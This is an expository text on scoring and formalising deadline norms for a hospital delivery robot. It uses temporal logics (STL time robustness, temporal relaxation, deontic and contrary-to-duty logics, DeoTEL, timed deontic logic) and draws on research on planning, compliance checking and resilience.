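Any delivery within 30 minutes beats any later one, as strict priority requires. But suppose the robot can either deliver within 30 minutes for certain with one beep, or take a silent route that exceeds 30 minutes one time in ten. The first plan scores 0.4 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is lower, so the robot takes the silent route. It accepts a one-in-ten chance of late medicine to avoid a beep, even though punctuality has priority. A planner that first maximised the chance of delivery within 30 minutes would choose the beep, even if the silent route were late only one time in a million.

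## Measuring how late a missed deadline is

Suppose a patient asks for medicine at minute 0 and the robot delivers it at minute 34, four minutes after the 30-minute limit. Spatial robustness does not measure those four minutes, because it depends only on how near the robot came to the bed by minute 30. If the robot had to come within 1 metre but came no closer than 12 metres by then, it scores −11. A robot that parks 3 metres from the bed and never delivers the medicine gets a better score, −2.

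Donzé and Maler's time robustness measures the violation in minutes instead of metres.

### Looking forward and looking back

Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, restate the definition for traces with one entry per time step. For a single condition p at time t, there are two scores:

- Right time robustness is the number of steps after t for which p keeps the truth value it has at t.
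- Left time robustness is the same number counted backwards from t.

Either number gets a minus sign if p is false at t. Scores combine as they do in spatial robustness, so "always" takes the lowest score and "eventually" takes the highest.

Let p be "the medicine is at the bedside", which is false before the request and stays true after the delivery. The table gives the scores of F[0,30] p, with one reading per minute and a log that ends at minute 60.

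| Delivery at minute | Minutes to spare | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 8 | 38 | 8 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 31 | −1 | 0 | −∞ |
| 34 | −4 | −3 | −∞ |

For the delivery at minute 34, p is false at minute 30 and at the next three readings, so minute 30 scores −3. Every earlier minute scores lower, so "eventually" also scores −3. In continuous time, p stays false until minute 34, so the definition in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives −4.

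The lateness shows up in the right score, but the time to spare shows up in the left one. For the delivery at minute 22, the right score of 38 is only the time the medicine then spends at the bedside. This is because the right score concerns moving events earlier, which is what a late delivery needs, and the left score concerns moving them later, which is what would spoil a punctual one. (Rodionova and colleagues swap the two names in their later papers, where "left" is the direction in which events may move. Here, "right" always means looking forward.)

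As with spatial robustness, a score of zero does not show whether the robot satisfied the formula. The delivery at minute 31 has a right score of 0 although it is late. Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022), in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, point out that a robot that satisfies a condition only at the last permitted step also scores 0, so the measure does not distinguish a narrow success from a near miss.

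### Scores for events

The definition works badly for events. If p is *deliver*, which is true for a single reading at minute 22, both scores are 0, although the delivery could have come eight minutes later. A score is positive only if p stays true at some fixed moment while events shift, which is impossible for a condition that is true for only one reading.

The trigger causes the same problem. "If *request*, then F[0,30] p" means "no request, or F[0,30] p". The request lasts for one reading, so "no request" scores 0 at the moment of the request, and "or" takes the higher score, 0 rather than −3. The complete medicine norm therefore scores 0 however late the medicine is. Keeping *request* true until the delivery, which also closed the loophole in suspension costs, restores the −3.

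The 2022 paper by Rodionova and colleagues also defines a synchronous version, which shifts the truth value of the whole formula in time instead of the conditions inside it. If the delivery happens at minute 22, F[0,30] *deliver* is true when evaluated at any minute from −8 to 22, so its left score at minute 0 is correctly 8.

Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues (2026), in *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, start from event logs. Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is MTL without intervals that consist of a single instant. In their definition, a proposition scores plus or minus infinity, so only the time limits contribute finite numbers. For a limit that runs from the request, the score is

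request time + limit − delivery time.

This gives 0 + 30 − 34 = −4 for the late delivery and +8 for the one at minute 22, and it works for the complete norm. If a window opens later, the score is the smaller of the distances to its two ends. The nurse norm's window runs from minute 30 to minute 35, so a message at minute 32 scores 2. A message at minute 28 is two minutes early and scores −2.

Silvetti and colleagues prove that the verdict cannot change if the errors in the recorded times total less than the size of the score. A delivery recorded with eight minutes to spare would still be on time if its request had been logged three minutes late and the delivery itself four minutes early.

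They applied the measure to a month of simulated deliveries by robots in Ghent University Hospital. One norm required a robot to load each item within 20 seconds of its creation. With 10 robots and no sabotage, the median score was −558 seconds. With 20 robots it was −21, and with 40 it was 20, the best possible. A second norm limited the time from loading to delivery. With 10 robots, its median score was −650, but a quarter of the scores were −5,661 or lower and another quarter were 9 or higher.

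Silvetti and colleagues warn that one very late delivery can determine the score of a whole trace, because "always" takes the minimum. If a ward scores shifts this way, a shift with one delivery 40 minutes late and nineteen on time gets the same score as a shift with all twenty 40 minutes late.

### One long noise or many short ones

The quiet norm requires silence at every moment of the hour, so its time robustness is set by the worst moment. In continuous time, noises that begin and end within the hour score as follows:

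| Noise during the quiet hour | Total noise | Time robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One noise of ten minutes | 10 minutes | −10 |
| Three noises of ten minutes | 30 minutes | −10 |
| Ten noises of one minute | 10 minutes | −1 |

The score is the length of the longest noise. It improves on spatial robustness, which depends only on the loudest moment, but it ignores the number of interruptions and the total length of the noise. A patient woken ten times may well have had a worse hour than one woken once, yet the ten short noises get the mildest score. With one reading per minute, they score 0, the same as some hours of silence.

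Noise that crosses the start or end of the quiet hour also distorts the scores. If the robot vacuums from minute 58 to minute 70, the right score is −12, although only two of those minutes fall within the quiet hour. The left score is −2. If the robot starts vacuuming half an hour before the patient falls asleep and stops a minute afterwards, the left score is too harsh instead, at −31, while the right score is −1.

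*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) extends STL to the total time a condition holds. A norm for a ward could then require at least 58 quiet minutes in the hour. This would treat one ten-minute noise the same as ten one-minute noises, so if interruptions matter, the encoding would also have to count how often a noise starts.

### Planning for time to spare

A planner can use these scores to leave a margin for delays. The 2021 method by Rodionova and colleagues turns time robustness into a mixed-integer program. For each condition and time step, a binary variable is 1 if the condition is true. Two counters run backwards from the end of the plan and count unbroken runs of true and false entries. In the example with a delivery at minute 34, the counter for false entries is 4 at minute 30. Leaving out minute 30 itself and applying the minus sign gives a score of −3. The program searches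 for the movements that give the whole formula the highest score.

In one simulation, a drone had to stay above an altitude of 20 from step 20 to step 30 and below 10 from step 60 to step 70. The planner took 0.34 seconds to find a flight with a right score of 23. In another simulation, two robots had to take turns watching a region and recharging. The solver took about 50 seconds to find the best score, 14 steps, but only about 2 seconds when Rodionova and colleagues asked for a score of exactly 5. Ward staff who know how long delays usually are may therefore do better to ask for enough margin to cover them than for as much as possible.

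A plan that maximizes the right score can still have no tolerance for delay. In *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023), a simulated robot had to visit zone A between steps 10 and 14 and zone B between steps 19 and 23. The plan with the best right score could run up to 10 steps early and still satisfy the specification, but it reached zone B at step 23, the last permitted step, so a one-step delay would have violated it.

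The combined score counts how many steps one can move from t in both directions before the condition changes. Maximizing it produced a plan that tolerates a shift of four steps either way. The plan took 12.4 seconds to compute, compared with 3.0 for the right score and 4.8 for the left. The left score is enough for a plain deadline such as the medicine norm, because the medicine can come early. The combined score suits appointments, such as meeting a nurse at a lift.

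When several robots work together, one may be late while the others are on time. *Efficient STL Control Synthesis under Asynchronous Temporal Robustness Constraints* (Yu, Yin and Lindemann, 2023) describes a robot that must stay close to another from step 6 to step 9. The earlier methods shift the condition "the robots are close" in time as a unit, so they cannot represent a delay to only one robot. Yu and colleagues shift each robot's path separately and require the plan to work for every combination of shifts up to a given size.

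If each of two robots may be up to two steps early or late, there are 25 combinations at each of the four steps, or 100 in all. Many of these describe the same pair of positions. For example, a robot that is one step early at step 6 is where it should be at step 7. Removing the duplicates leaves 52. In tests, this kind of reduction made planning more than ten times faster.

These methods all assume that a delay shifts a path by a fixed amount of time. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas, 2022) notes that the methods do not cover changes of speed. A robot with a weak battery that drives at half speed falls further behind every minute, so a four-minute margin protects only the start of its round.

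### Learning to leave a margin

The planners above need a model of how the robot moves. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses Q-learning, which estimates from repeated trials how much reward each action leads to. The robot's current position is not enough to tell whether a delayed version of its path would still satisfy the task, so the state also includes the robot's most recent positions.

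In one task, a simulated warehouse robot had to reach a storage area within 14 steps and stay there for two. To allow for a delay of up to two steps, the learning algorithm stored the last four positions. After 10,000 training episodes, the robot succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 1,000 test runs, and 96.3 per cent of runs would still have succeeded with the delay. In a harder task, it had to visit two loading stations every three steps. It succeeded in 64.8 per cent of runs, and 55 per cent would still have succeeded with a delay of one step.

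Most runs in the harder task succeeded, but the average time robustness was −3.76. Since successful runs score at least 0, the failed ones must have averaged about −11 or worse. An average score can therefore make it hard to see that some runs were punctual and others very bad.

### Stretching the time limits

If the robot cannot meet every deadline, it may be more useful to ask which deadlines would have to move, and by how much. Time-window temporal logic, developed by Vasile, Aksaray and Belta, was an early way to do this. Its formulas combine tasks that have a duration and a window, such as "stay at the bed for 2 minutes, within the first 30". If no plan fits, a planner can extend the windows and look for the plan that needs the least extra time. A robot that reaches the bed at minute 34 and stays until minute 36 needs a six-minute extension, because it has to finish within the window.

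Buyukkocak and Aksaray applied this idea to STL. Their planner may lengthen the window of an "eventually" task and shorten the window of an "always" task. It divides each change by the largest change the designer allows, so a task scores 0 if the robot does it as written and 1 if the robot drops it. The score for several tasks is the average of their individual scores.

With one-minute steps, the window F[0,30] contains 31 steps. If the designer allows an extension of the same length, the delivery at minute 34 scores 4/31, or about 0.13. A delivery at minute 61 scores 1, the same as no delivery.

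In the case study, a simulated robot could not meet all three of its time limits. The plan with the smallest relaxation reached one region four steps early, the next region six steps late and the last region two steps late, and scored 0.277. Maximizing right time robustness gave a plan that scored 0.465, but solving took almost 19 minutes instead of 39 seconds.

The two measures also lead to different decisions about when to drop a task. In another test, the plan with the best time robustness missed all three time windows, because the robot attempted a task it could not do in time and was then late for the others. The relaxation planner dropped that task and completed the other two on time. Dropping a task is sensible for a delivery robot in a factory, but on a hospital ward that task might be delivering a patient's medicine.

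The relaxation score is a poor fit for the quiet norm because it trims the hour only from its ends, and the middle must stay quiet. The penalty is 1/61 for a beep at the very start, 21/61 for a beep at minute 20, and 1 for a beep at minute 30, the same as for an hour of vacuuming. The penalty for the beep at minute 20 would not change if the robot had also been noisy for the whole of the first 20 minutes.

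Extending a deadline cannot repair some violations, such as a robot entering a forbidden room. Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018) therefore introduced the hybrid distance for MITL, a weighted sum of the time by which a run misses its limits and the number of breaches that extra time could not repair. With weights of 0.1 per minute and 0.9 per breach, one breach counts as much as nine minutes of lateness. The robot would then enter a forbidden room to reduce its lateness by ten minutes, but not by eight.

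Ahlberg and Dimarogonas (2019) added hard constraints, which the robot must always satisfy, and minimized the hybrid distance only for the soft ones. If staying out of the forbidden room is a hard constraint, the robot may not enter it, however late it would otherwise be. *Online Motion Planning with Soft Metric Interval Temporal Logic in Unknown Dynamic Environment* (2021) also separates missed time limits from other violations and minimizes their cost.

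### Does harm grow evenly with lateness?

Time robustness and the hybrid distance count every late minute equally, but some late minutes may harm a patient more than others. A meal that is an hour late is perhaps twice as bad as one that is half an hour late, so a linear penalty is reasonable until the next meal. For a dose of a drug that leaves the blood slowly, the first few minutes of delay hardly matter, and the harm grows faster the longer the patient waits. For a fire alarm, the first few minutes of delay cause most of the harm, and a call an hour late is little worse than one half an hour late.

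The curves below are examples of these three shapes. L is the number of minutes late, up to 120, and 1 is the worst harm lateness can do in each case.

| Minutes late | Meal: L/120 | Dose: (L/120)² | Alarm: 1 − 0.5^(L/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.06 | almost 1 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | almost 1 |

The shape of the curve determines how a robot should divide a delay. Suppose it has to be late by 20 minutes in total for two patients. With meals, any division does the same harm. With doses, making both patients wait 10 minutes does half as much harm as making one wait 20. With alarms, concentrating the delay on one does less harm. If the robot must be late by four minutes in total for two equally serious alarms, answering each two minutes late gives a total harm of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while answering one at once and the other four minutes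 late gives 0.75.

A planner that maximizes time robustness improves the worst case, so it would split the delay evenly each time, which is right for the doses but wrong for the alarms. A planner that adds up late minutes would rate the options equally in all three cases. Buyukkocak and Aksaray's score rises in a straight line and then stays flat, which suits a meal that the next meal replaces. It does not suit a painkiller, because bringing it after minute 60 would not improve the score.

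Harm can also start before the deadline. A patient in pain is already suffering when the request is made, and minute 31 is hardly worse than minute 29. If the ward wants to penalize the violation as well as the delay, it can add a fixed penalty at minute 30. For some drugs, a very late dose is worse than none because the next one is nearly due. The scores above can't express this because they never rank a missing delivery above a late one.

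Some methods let a designer shape the penalty. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, attach weights to tasks and to the times at which the robot does them. These weights apply only inside a formula's window, so they can reflect lateness only if the window extends beyond the deadline. Halder and colleagues' violation bands would give a stepped penalty curve, for instance with one band for up to five minutes late and another for up to half an hour.

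A mixed-integer planner can handle any penalty curve, because it already has a binary variable for each minute at which the robot might deliver. The designer gives each minute its own penalty, adds one more variable for "never" and requires exactly one of the variables to be 1. If the planner considers deliveries up to minute 120, it needs 122 variables instead of 31. The extra variables let the designer give "never" a lower penalty than minute 115, so the robot skips a dose when it is safer to wait for the next one.

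## What the robot owes after a missed deadline

If the medicine has not arrived by minute 30, the robot acquires a new duty to tell a nurse within five minutes. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone has broken another obligation. Duties to apologise, pay a fine or confess have the same form. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds another example in Article 20 of that act.

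### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that such obligations cause trouble for logics of obligation. On the ward, the puzzle consists of four sentences:

1. The robot ought to deliver the medicine on time.
2. It ought to be that if the robot delivers on time, it does not report a delay.
3. If the robot does not deliver on time, it ought to report a delay.
4. The robot does not deliver on time.

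All four sentences can be true together. Let *k* stand for delivering on time, *a* for reporting a delay and O for "it ought to be that". In standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, the sentences become O *k*, O (*k* → ¬*a*), ¬*k* → O *a* and ¬*k*. The first two imply O ¬*a*, and the last two imply O *a*. Under this logic's axiom D, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, so the four formulas contradict each other.

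The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* reviews the obvious repairs. Dropping axiom D removes the contradiction, but the robot then has an obligation to report and an obligation not to, and in logics of this type one such dilemma makes everything obligatory. Rewriting sentence 3 as O (¬*k* → *a*) makes it a consequence of sentence 1, so the nurse norm would add nothing to the medicine norm. Some consistent versions also imply O (*k* ∧ *a*), which means the robot ought to deliver the medicine on time and report that it is late.

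Adding times works better. At 14:00, when the robot can still be punctual, it ought not to report a delay at 14:32. At 14:30, when it has missed the deadline, it ought to report one at 14:32. These obligations concern the same message but hold at different times, so they do not conflict. In the temporal logic described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conditional duty becomes an actual one only when its condition is settled, meaning that no one can change it any more.

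A delay can become inevitable before the deadline. If the robot is ten minutes from the bedside at 14:22, it can't arrive by 14:30, so on this view it already ought to tell the nurse. The interval version of the nurse norm starts its window only at 14:30.

Adding times to duties does not remove the contradiction when all the duties apply at once. In an example by Prakken and Sergot, the rules for a holiday cottage say that there must be no dog, that there must be no warning sign if there is no dog, and that there must be a sign if there is one. If there is a dog, the contradiction returns, because the dog and the sign belong to the same moment. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) makes the same objection to temporal solutions.

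A ward could have a similar set of rules. The robot must stay out of the corridor at night, and its warning light must be on if it is in the corridor and off otherwise. As compliance formulas, these are G ¬*corridor*, G (*corridor* → *light*) and G (¬*corridor* → ¬*light*). A robot in the corridor breaks one of them if its light is on and two if its light is off. No contradiction arises, and a planner that counts violations would switch the light on. The formulas avoid the puzzle because they only classify traces as compliant or non-compliant, so they don't imply any statement about what the robot ought to do now.

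### A privacy act in LTL

Governatori argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that LTL may be unsuitable even for sorting traces. His argument concerns compensatory obligations, the contrary-to-duty obligations that make up for a violation. An agent that breaks a rule and then compensates still counts as compliant, though less than ideally so.

His example is an invented privacy act modelled on Australian law:

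- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at once, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the company for collecting it, but does not mean the collection was permitted. Collecting the medical information was therefore illegal, and nothing excuses that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed.

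A stands for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. Governatori writes prohibitions with "always" (G) and permissions with "eventually" (F), because in most logics of obligation an act is permitted when it is not prohibited, and ¬G ¬A is equivalent to F A.

He expresses compensation with the operator ⊗, an idea that goes back to Governatori and Rotolo's *Logic of Violations* (2006). A chain such as a ⊗ b ⊗ c means that a is obligatory, b is obligatory if the agent violates a, and c is obligatory if the agent violates b as well. In the LTL version, φ ⊗ ψ is true of a trace if φ is true at every moment, or if φ is false at some moment and ψ is true then or later.

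| Rule | Intended meaning | Why it is true of the company's run |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without an order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it | The company destroys the information |
| C → F A | With an order, collecting personal information is permitted | There is no order |
| G ¬A → G ¬D | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | G ¬A is false, because the company collects personal information |
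| F A → F D | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | The company collects both |

All four rules are true at every moment of the run, so a program that checked them would report that the company had complied.

A company can also break the same rules while doing what the act allows. If a company without a court order collects only personal information and destroys it unread, the act excuses it, but F A → F D is false. If a company obtains a court order and never uses it, C → F A is false.

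### Sorting every run into three classes

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame these results on the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen", so a formula that treats it that way says nothing about whether LTL can express the act. They sort the runs with three ordinary LTL formulas, the first slightly shortened here:

| Class | Formula |
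|---|---|
| Compliant | G (C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Weakly compliant | F (¬C ∧ A) ∧ G ((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G (¬C → ¬D) |
| Violating | F (¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))) |

They state that every run belongs to exactly one class, and this is easy to check. A run is violating if, without an order, the company ever collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never destroys. Either case makes the formulas for the other two classes false. Otherwise, the run is weakly compliant if the company ever collects personal information without an order, and compliant if it never does. Governatori's run is violating because the company collects medical information without an order.

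Governatori had partly anticipated this reply. He concedes that he has refuted only one formalisation, and that someone could work out which runs are lawful and write formulas to fit them. He calls this useless because people would have to do the legal reasoning first, and a system would always pass a check against formulas derived from it.

Alechina and colleagues derived their formulas from the act, so a program could test them on any company's records and find violations nobody expected. The complaint about checking therefore does not apply to them. The complaint about legal reasoning is fair, because someone had to notice that permission to collect personal information depends only on the court order, and then write C wherever the act refers to that permission. If parliament later allowed collection with consent, someone would have to replace C with "C or consent" throughout all three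 formulas.

An earlier extension of LTL leaves more of this work to a program. Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, formalised American rules for blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, except as specified in another rule, which exempts source plasma. In their logic, every run conforms to a permission, since nobody can violate one. When the condition of a permission is met, the program attaches a note to that moment, and the obligation to test applies only where there is no such note. Each sentence of the regulation keeps its own formula. They warn that combining the sentences by hand can make the formulas exponentially longer. The testing rule alone has six exceptions, which other statements qualify further.

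Alechina and colleagues' formulas also set no deadline for the reparation. A company could keep illegal data for decades and still claim that it would destroy them. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a real law would set a time limit. They also note that "not read until destroyed" would express B better.

Both changes fit into one formula. With time in days and a limit of one week, F B becomes ¬*read* U[0,7] *destroy*. A company is then violating if it reads the data on day 2 and destroys them on day 3, or if it destroys them unread on day 8. If the designer replaces F B in both places where it occurs, every run still belongs to exactly one class.

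### An obligation that repeats itself

Soldà and colleagues go further and represent the obligations themselves. Their logic, DeoTEL, extends answer set programming, in which a program draws conclusions from rules and may assume some things by default until it has evidence against them. A trace records what is true, obligatory or forbidden at each moment.

Obligations with deadlines use a device called a repeater. While a repeater is in force, the formula it carries is true. It stays in force at the next moment unless one of its stopping conditions is true now or a rule cancels it at that next moment. For a requirement *l* and a deadline δ, the two main kinds of obligation are:

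- Maintenance: the repeater carries O *l* and stops at δ.
- Achievement: the repeater carries (δ ∨ *l*) → O *l* and stops at δ or *l*.

The achievement definition looks odd at first, because it creates no obligation while the robot may still wait. With a limit of three steps, a missed delivery goes like this:

| Step | Event | Repeater | Obligation to deliver now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *request* | In force | No |
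| 1 | None | In force | No |
| 2 | None | In force | No |
| 3 | *due*, without a delivery | In force for the last time | Yes, and violated |

If the robot had delivered at step 1, the obligation would have appeared and been fulfilled at that step. Each wait therefore produces a single fulfilment or violation. A maintenance obligation produces a fulfilment or violation at every step, so ten noisy minutes in the quiet hour count as ten violations.

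In DeoTEL, a violation requires explicit information that the robot did not deliver. The absence of a delivery from the record is not enough, so a ward that wants to count it as a failure must add a rule for that.

### Quarantine, fines and cancelled duties

Soldà and colleagues test the logic on rules for a pandemic. Someone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative. If they are in quarantine when they test positive, they must also report this before the negative test. They are forbidden to report being in quarantine while they are violating it.

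Suppose a person tests positive at home on Monday, goes out from Tuesday onwards and tests negative on Friday without having reported. Friday is the last chance to report, so reporting is obligatory, but it is also forbidden because the person is still out. Under axiom D this would be a contradiction.

DeoTEL weakens the axiom. An act may be both obligatory and forbidden at the same moment if the trace records whether it happened, because the person has then violated one of the two norms. The person breaks the prohibition by reporting on Friday, or the obligation by not reporting that day. They could have avoided the dilemma by reporting on Monday.

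The weaker axiom also suits a version of the quiet norm in which the robot must not beep, but if it does beep, it must beep softly. Beeping softly is a way of beeping, so a robot that beeps seems to have an obligation to beep. Philosophers call this the gentle murder paradox. In DeoTEL the obligation and the prohibition can coexist, because the robot has already violated the prohibition.

Compensation requires one more rule. In the example, violating the quarantine creates an achievement obligation to pay a fine by the end of the month. Every day outside triggers this rule, but all the triggers start the same repeater, so someone who goes out on three days and then pays once owes nothing more. Someone who pays after the first day and then goes out again owes another fine. If each day should carry a separate fine, the designer needs a separate proposition for each payment.

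The nurse norm has the same form. A missed delivery deadline triggers it, and it requires the robot to send a message within five minutes. The designer also has to add a rule for the late medicine, because the repeater stops at *due* and the duty to deliver would otherwise end when the robot misses the deadline.

Rules can also cancel a repeater. For example, the duties to stay in quarantine and to report end when the lockdown ends. On the ward, a patient might withdraw a request. In LTL the designer would have to rewrite the medicine norm as G (*request* → ((*deliver* ∨ *withdraw*) R ¬*due*)), but in DeoTEL the designer only has to add a rule that *withdraw* cancels the repeater.

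Other rules apply only by default. For example, a person must stay in quarantine unless they have explicit permission to leave, and an emergency gives them that permission until it is over. Governatori's privacy act can be written in this style, one rule at a time, without sorting the runs in advance. Collecting personal or medical information is forbidden by default. A court order permits collecting personal information, and whenever that is permitted, collecting medical information is too. In his example, the company collects both without a court order, so it violates both prohibitions. Destroying the personal information compensates for only one of the violations.

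### What the extra expressiveness costs

Deciding whether a set of DeoTEL rules has a solution is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the rules. Soldà and colleagues identify a fragment for which the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL. In this fragment, a rule's conclusion never concerns an earlier moment than its conditions, and no conclusion may circularly support itself. All the examples in their paper are in this fragment.

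A program can translate rules from this fragment into LTL, and the result is only polynomially longer. The translation adds propositions for what is obligatory and what is forbidden, so a program can do much of the work that Governatori, in the dispute about the privacy act, thought people would have to do. For rules of this kind, his objection is therefore to writing the LTL by hand.

Soldà and colleagues have not yet implemented their logic, although existing solvers should be able to run the translated rules. The logic covers one agent and has no clock, so a timer must supply *due*. Other formalisms are at an earlier stage. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds obligations to the situation calculus, a logic of actions and their effects, but leaves violations and reparation for future work.

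### A clock that starts at the violation

Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider (2021), in *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic*, put the clock into the obligation. O[0,30](*deliver*) means that the robot must deliver between minutes 0 and 30. With ▷ for their reparation operator, the two norms become

O[0,30](*deliver*) ▷ O[0,5](*tell*).

The interval after ▷ is measured from the moment of the violation. An unmet obligation is violated when its interval ends, and a prohibition is violated at the first forbidden act. Here the robot must send the message between minutes 30 and 35, as in the STL formula, but the designer doesn't have to add up the times or repeat the condition that nothing has arrived.

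In their online shop example, the customer should accept a delivery at home between days 3 and 5. If this fails, the customer must collect the goods from the post office within seven days of a notice, and may return them within 30 days. If the notice comes on day 5 and the customer collects the goods on day 18, the violation becomes final on day 12.

The logic evaluates each trace on whether the agent did its duty and whether it used its rights. A customer who keeps the goods has not used the right to return them, but has not violated any norm. This avoids misreading "permitted" as "will eventually happen". However, a permission cannot act as an exception to a prohibition in this logic. If the two overlap, Kharraz and colleagues classify them as conflicting, so the privacy act would need to be handled differently.

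Norms can also have triggers. The obligation O[0,480](*deliver* |[0,30] *request*) covers a request at any time in an eight-hour shift and allows 30 minutes for the delivery. But the definition applies only to the first request in the interval, so a robot could ignore all later ones without violating the norm. Prohibitions with triggers do cover every occurrence. The logic also has no "and" or "not" and allows only one action at a time, so it can't represent a robot that hands over the medicine while messaging the nurse.

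### How soon the ward returns to normal

The logics of reparation ask whether the robot did what it owed. Another approach measures how well the robot recovers. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, require that a condition φ become true again within time α and then stay true for at least time β:

¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ.

The score is a pair of numbers. Recoverability is α minus the time the recovery took, and durability is the time φ then stayed true, minus β. Suppose φ means that no medicine is overdue, and the ward wants any delay cleared within 10 minutes and no new one for two hours. Starting from the moment a dose becomes overdue, three robots might score as follows:

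| Robot | Dose overdue for | Next overdue dose after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 minutes | 60 minutes | (6, −60) |
| B | 25 minutes | 200 minutes | (−15, 80) |
| C | 8 minutes | 150 minutes | (2, 30) |

Robot C ranks highest because it meets both limits, although A recovered faster and B stayed punctual for longer. Chen and colleagues do not rank A against B because neither is better on both measures. Time robustness would measure how long each dose was overdue but not how long the recovery lasted. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) presents a controller that tries to maximise both the speed of recovery and how long it lasts.

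Putting "always" before a requirement on these scores applies it at every moment, including the last minute that φ holds before a new delay. Durability is far too short at that minute because φ is about to fail. Any new delay during the shift therefore makes the formula false, however quickly the robot deals with it. A designer who wants a verdict on each late dose should apply the requirement only when a dose becomes overdue.

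The end of a recording causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues analysed a simulated 130-second drone flight, with α and β both set to 4 seconds. The drone never broke its height limit, but its worst score for that limit was (4, −4), because no time was left at the last moment to show durability.

"Resilience" can also mean the largest disturbance a system can withstand while still satisfying its formula, as in *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025). This sense concerns avoiding a violation rather than recovering from one.

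### The medicine norm and the nurse norm together

A ward has to decide what the message to the nurse is for before writing the two norms together. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* distinguishes compensation that offers a less ideal alternative from compensation that serves as a penalty. If the nurse responds to the robot's message by bringing the medicine, that is an alternative to the robot's delivery. If the nurse only notes the delay, the robot still has to deliver the medicine.

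For a ward where the robot still owes it, let *miss* stand for *request* ∧ G[0,30] ¬*deliver*. The ward can then use three formulas, the last of which gives the late delivery its own deadline:

- Deadline: G (*request* → F[0,30] *deliver*)
- Report: G (*miss* → F[30,35] *tell*)
- Late delivery: G (*miss* → F[30,60] *deliver*)

The table shows which of them a robot keeps after a request at minute 0.

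| Delivery | Message | Deadline | Report | Late delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 22 | None | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Minute 34 | Minute 32 | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Minute 34 | None | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| None | Minute 32 | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| None | None | Broken | Broken | Broken |

In Alechina and colleagues' terms, the robot that delivers at minute 22 is compliant, the one that delivers at minute 34 and sends the message is weakly compliant, and the other three are violating. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) likewise counts a process as non-compliant if any violation remains uncompensated. If the nurse takes over the delivery, the ward can drop the last formula, and a robot that only sends the message becomes weakly compliant. Under the SLEEC rule with "otherwise", that robot is compliant without qualification.

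Like the SLEEC rule, these formulas don't count an early warning. Widening the window to F[0,35] *tell* would count it, but a robot could then send a message with every request, just in case, and never have to send another. A better trigger is a proposition *hopeless*, which becomes true when no route can get the medicine there in time. The formula G (*hopeless* → F[0,5] *tell*) requires a robot that is ten minutes away at minute 22 to tell the nurse by minute 27. The robot's planner can determine when *hopeless* is true because it already computes the travel times.

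### Whether a message can pay for being late

Suppose the robot could clean a room instead of fetching the medicine, and its planner assigns 5 points to cleaning. If the ward has only the rule "deliver within 30 minutes or tell the nurse by minute 35", the highest-scoring plan is to clean the room and send the message.

Giving the missed deadline its own penalty does not remove the problem, because a planner that adds up points will accept any finite penalty if another job earns enough points to outweigh it. With a penalty of 3, the robot still cleans the room. A penalty of 8 makes it fetch the medicine, but only until somebody offers it a job worth 9.

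People sometimes do the same. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* describes a field study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which Israeli day-care centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy, which displaced their earlier reasons for being on time. A planner's only reason to be on time is the penalty, so a higher penalty will not make it less punctual.

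Under some norms, a robot may miss a deadline if it compensates for doing so. The online shop loses little if a customer prefers the post office, so a robot that collects parcels may choose whichever option is more convenient. Under the medicine norm, however, the message lets the nurse limit further harm but does not undo the patient's half hour of pain, so a planner should not count it as making up for the delay.

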